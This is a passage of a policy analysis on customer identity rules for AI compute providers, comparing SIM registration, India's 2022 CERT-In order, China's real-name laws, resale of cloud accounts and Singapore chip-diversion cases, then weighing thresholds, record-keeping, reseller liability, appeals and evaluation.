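The rule therefore has to work by detecting nominees. Suppose the customer pays the whole $4.84 million in advance, and the provider keeps the money if it discovers the nominee. If it does so halfway through the 90 days, the customer loses $2.42 million of unused service. A 1 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $24,200, almost five times the price of the nominee. At a 25 percent chance, the expected loss is $605,000. Better detection can therefore deter customers much more than a higher price for nominees. Detection would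 matter less to a customer that paid by the week, or to one that had no lawful way to get the chips and was willing to take the risk.

The provider can afford to look, whereas a phone shop would lose money if it spent even $5 investigating most customers.

### India's 2022 order

India has tried a universal identity rule for computing services. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud companies and providers of virtual servers to keep detailed records about their customers. The order also covered virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's IP address by sending traffic through the provider's servers.

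Providers had to record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, along with their ownership, dates of service, IP addresses and reason for hiring the service. They had to keep these records for at least five years after the customer left. The order had no size threshold, so in principle it covered a student's small server. The government postponed the duty to validate customers' details from June to September 25, 2022.

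Several VPN companies removed their servers from India instead of complying. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN did so around June 2022, and Proton VPN followed in September. Some continued to offer Indian IP addresses from servers in other countries, such as Singapore. People in India could still use these services without the companies recording their names. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, had said that providers unwilling to follow the rules were free to leave.

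Large cloud companies stayed, and Amazon opened a second group of Indian data centers in November 2022. The order seems to have driven away companies whose main product was privacy, while those with expensive buildings and corporate customers accepted it. A VPN company can move its servers much more easily than a cloud company can move a data center full of AI chips.

This is useful evidence about supply abroad, but it doesn't show whether the remaining providers recorded true names. India doesn't appear to have published figures on how often investigators used the records or found them accurate.

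India later also used app stores to put pressure on foreign VPN companies. Around the start of 2025, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after government orders. To regulate a foreign provider, a government needs control over something the provider depends on. The United States uses chips for this, but its 2024 proposal gave it less of this kind of control over foreign competitors.

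### China's real-name rules

China has gone further than India. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires people to give their real identity for phone service, internet access and many online services. A December 2022 law against telecom and online fraud specifically covers cloud services and server hosting, and it bans people from illegally selling, renting out or lending phone cards and online accounts.

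China therefore has most of what supporters of strict SIM registration recommend, including a national identity database and a ban on the trade in registered accounts, but people still borrow identities. In September 2021, soon after the government limited under-18s to about three hours of online gaming a week, the games company Tencent said it had sued or sent legal letters to more than 20 platforms that traded game accounts. When a teenager rents an adult's account, the register correctly shows who opened it but not who is playing, and the same can happen with a cloud account.

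Some evidence suggests a wider market. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) describes a Chinese-language wholesaler that advertises TikTok accounts with a "real-name verified" option. The listed price is about $3.20 per account, but it isn't clear whether that includes verified ones. DomainTools thinks the label means the accounts have passed China's identity check. This is uncertain because TikTok isn't available in mainland China and the label may refer to a check by TikTok itself.

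No published study appears to compare abuse of Chinese cloud services before and after these rules. China's experience is good evidence that people can pass strict checks with borrowed identities, but it doesn't show how common this is among companies that rent large numbers of chips.

### Cloud accounts for sale

People also sell ready-made accounts with American cloud companies. One site in the survey by DomainTools, a security company, offers accounts with Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, for $30, $45 or $70, possibly for different amounts of credit or processing power. The seller claims more than 2,500 sales. DomainTools examined the advertisements but doesn't report buying anything, so some of these sellers may be cheating their customers.

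DomainTools blames providers for keeping their identity checks weak, arguing that product teams want more sign-ups and often override colleagues who want stricter checks. It gives no figures for how often this happens, but South African phone operators had a similar conflict between selling more SIM cards and checking who bought them.

These accounts matter mainly if providers have a duty to identify every customer. A hacker who wants a few servers for a week can easily pay $70 for somebody else's account. That account is unlikely to be enough for someone who wants 760 H100s, because a provider would normally negotiate an order that large and ask how the customer will pay. An identity check that fails badly for small accounts may therefore work fairly well for large orders.

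### Restricted chips abroad

Chinese companies have used restricted chips outside China for years, often openly, because American export rules did not bar remote rental until November 2026. *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's repost of a New York Times report, says some Chinese companies built vast data centers in Southeast Asia in what was then a legal gray area.

Southeast Asia's compute rental market is large enough to have its own price index. Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"* (2026) announced daily prices for H100 and H200 chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia from September 1. The company described the region as the first stop for Chinese businesses expanding abroad. Much of this trade shows only that customers will go abroad for chips when the law allows it, not that they got past an identity check.

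Two investigations in Singapore are closer to that question, though both mainly concern where the chips went rather than who rented them. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over computer servers. Fortune's *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* (2025) cites a local report that one of them named a company called "Luxuriate Your Life" as the end user, allegedly falsely. Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* reports that investigators found links between one of the accused and a nominee shareholder. These are allegations, and the reports don't describe a verdict.

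The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that US officials suspect the company of passing chips on. Company records list a Singaporean as its sole director. The records may name the right person, but Cheong and Lim (2025), in *Who's the Singaporean behind firm at centre of Nvidia chips probe?*, could not establish where he was. The address of another company he owned was a co-working space, whose receptionist had no record of that company.

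Neither investigation seems to have begun with an identity check. The Singapore fraud case followed an anonymous tip. In the Megaspeed case, American officials noticed that the number of chips the company had imported didn't match the capacity of its known data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Comparing chip imports with data center capacity can expose a problem even when every name on the paperwork looks genuine. SIM cards are too cheap and numerous for a regulator to make a similar comparison.

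It's too early to judge the November rule, but restricting supply seems to have some effect. EconoTimes reported in late November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. It also reported that American limits on computing power could delay new models from the Chinese developers Z.AI and Moonshot AI. If those companies could easily replace the lost capacity through front companies, the limits would hardly delay them. Still, these delays are only predicted, and other problems could also hold up a model.

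### Design choices

#### Whom to cover

The phone evidence supports identifying only compute customers above a threshold. Universal SIM registration burdens honest people and small sellers, while offenders can often buy a line in another name for very little. The market in $30 cloud accounts suggests that a universal compute rule would have the same problem. A threshold would also reduce providers' incentive to drop small customers who cost more to check than they bring in.

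A threshold doesn't cover a hacker who rents ten servers. Monitoring that customer's account for signs of an attack is probably more useful than asking for a passport, just as limits on texts per SIM card can reduce spam without identifying anyone.

SIM registration offers little help in choosing a compute threshold. Chile's stricter check on people who want more than five SIM cards is a precedent for checking larger compute customers more closely, but its five-card limit doesn't help determine how many chips are dangerous.

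A limit on total supply can back up an identity rule because it doesn't depend on true names. Under the January 2026 chip rule, published in the Federal Register, total shipments of a qualifying chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A false name can change who gets those chips, but not how many may be shipped.

#### Where to keep the records

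The court rulings on Germany's and Mexico's phone registers favor leaving detailed files with providers. The security argument is less certain, because the source of Indonesia's reported leak is still unclear.

A limit on each customer works only if somebody can add up the customer's use across providers. Indonesia's limit on phone numbers applies to each operator separately, so a person can get more numbers by going to another operator, while Russia counts a person's lines across all operators. A compute regulator would similarly need a central record of each large customer's identity and total use.

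No phone register has had to add up usage across companies that have different names but the same hidden parent. The phone evidence supports counting across providers, but it doesn't show how to make that count accurate when the customers are companies.

#### Who is responsible for resellers

The phone evidence supports making the larger company responsible for its resellers, since South Africa's sellers had little reason of their own to refuse false registrations. Nigeria's fine gave MTN a reason to supervise its resellers, although there is no good measure of how much the sellers improved.

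Compute providers should be held responsible for failing to check a customer's identity, but not for being deceived despite a careful check. The GSMA objected when Turkey fined mobile operators whose customers had deceived them. If a compute provider faces the same penalty however carefully it checks, it may refuse every customer with a complicated ownership structure.

Regulators could send test customers to find out which sellers check identities properly. Journalists in South Africa and investigators in the Philippines exposed weak SIM checks this way, and the experiment with company sellers used the same method on a much larger scale. A compute regulator could use a company with a concealed parent to request chips from providers and resellers, then stop before any service began.

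SIM registration offers little evidence about foreign resellers, because phone shops are usually within the regulator's reach. The American rule is meant to deal with resellers outside that reach by threatening the supply of chips. Stan reports that Commerce may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing new license requirements or adding companies to the Entity List. Nobody yet knows how often the government will carry out these threats or how resellers will respond.

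#### Appeals

People with valid papers have lost phone service because a database was wrong or an operator's system failed. A rule that requires compute providers to refuse customers in advance needs a way to correct such mistakes quickly.

A customer that has prepaid for 760 H100s at $2.95 an hour loses about $54,000 of computing a day if the provider wrongly suspends it. A right to complain does little for a small company if the answer takes six months. The rule could set a deadline of, for example, ten working days and require someone outside the sales and compliance teams to review the decision. The provider should also have to record how many refusals it reversed, since Mexico's figures don't show how many suspensions were mistakes.

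The phone evidence doesn't show how much a provider should tell a customer it refuses. An honest company needs to know which document or owner caused the refusal to correct the error, but a front company could use the same explanation to prepare a better application. It would be a reasonable compromise to give the customer a shorter explanation and let a reviewer see the full file, but SIM registration provides no test of this.

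#### Evaluation and an expiry date

No good study has measured SIM registration's effect on crime, and this is the strongest argument for requiring an evaluation of compute rules from the start. The government should also set the standard for success beforehand, because otherwise supporters can answer every disappointing result by asking for stricter checks.

Mexico's staggered phone deadlines made it possible to compare large groups that started on different dates. A regulator can't do that with a few dozen compute customers, but it could use test customers instead. If providers caught 14 of 20 test customers with concealed parent companies, the estimated detection rate would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish a system that catches many fronts from one that catches almost none. A determined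 state would hide its ownership more skillfully than the test customers, so the real detection rate would probably be lower.

The regulator could also publish how many customers providers refused, how many of those won an appeal, and how many customers were later found to be fronts. Reviewing the fronts would show whether the provider had missed something in its own file or had never had the information it needed.

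An expiry date would make the government publish the results, because the rule would end unless officials renewed it. When Mexico abolished its first phone register, it also had to destroy the data, and an expiring compute rule should include the same duty. No SIM law seems to have expired because an evaluation failed to show results, so the phone evidence doesn't show how well this works. A fixed date could encourage restricted companies to wait for the rule to end, or make providers reluctant to invest in better checks. A term of several years, with the evaluation due well before the end, would reduce both problems.
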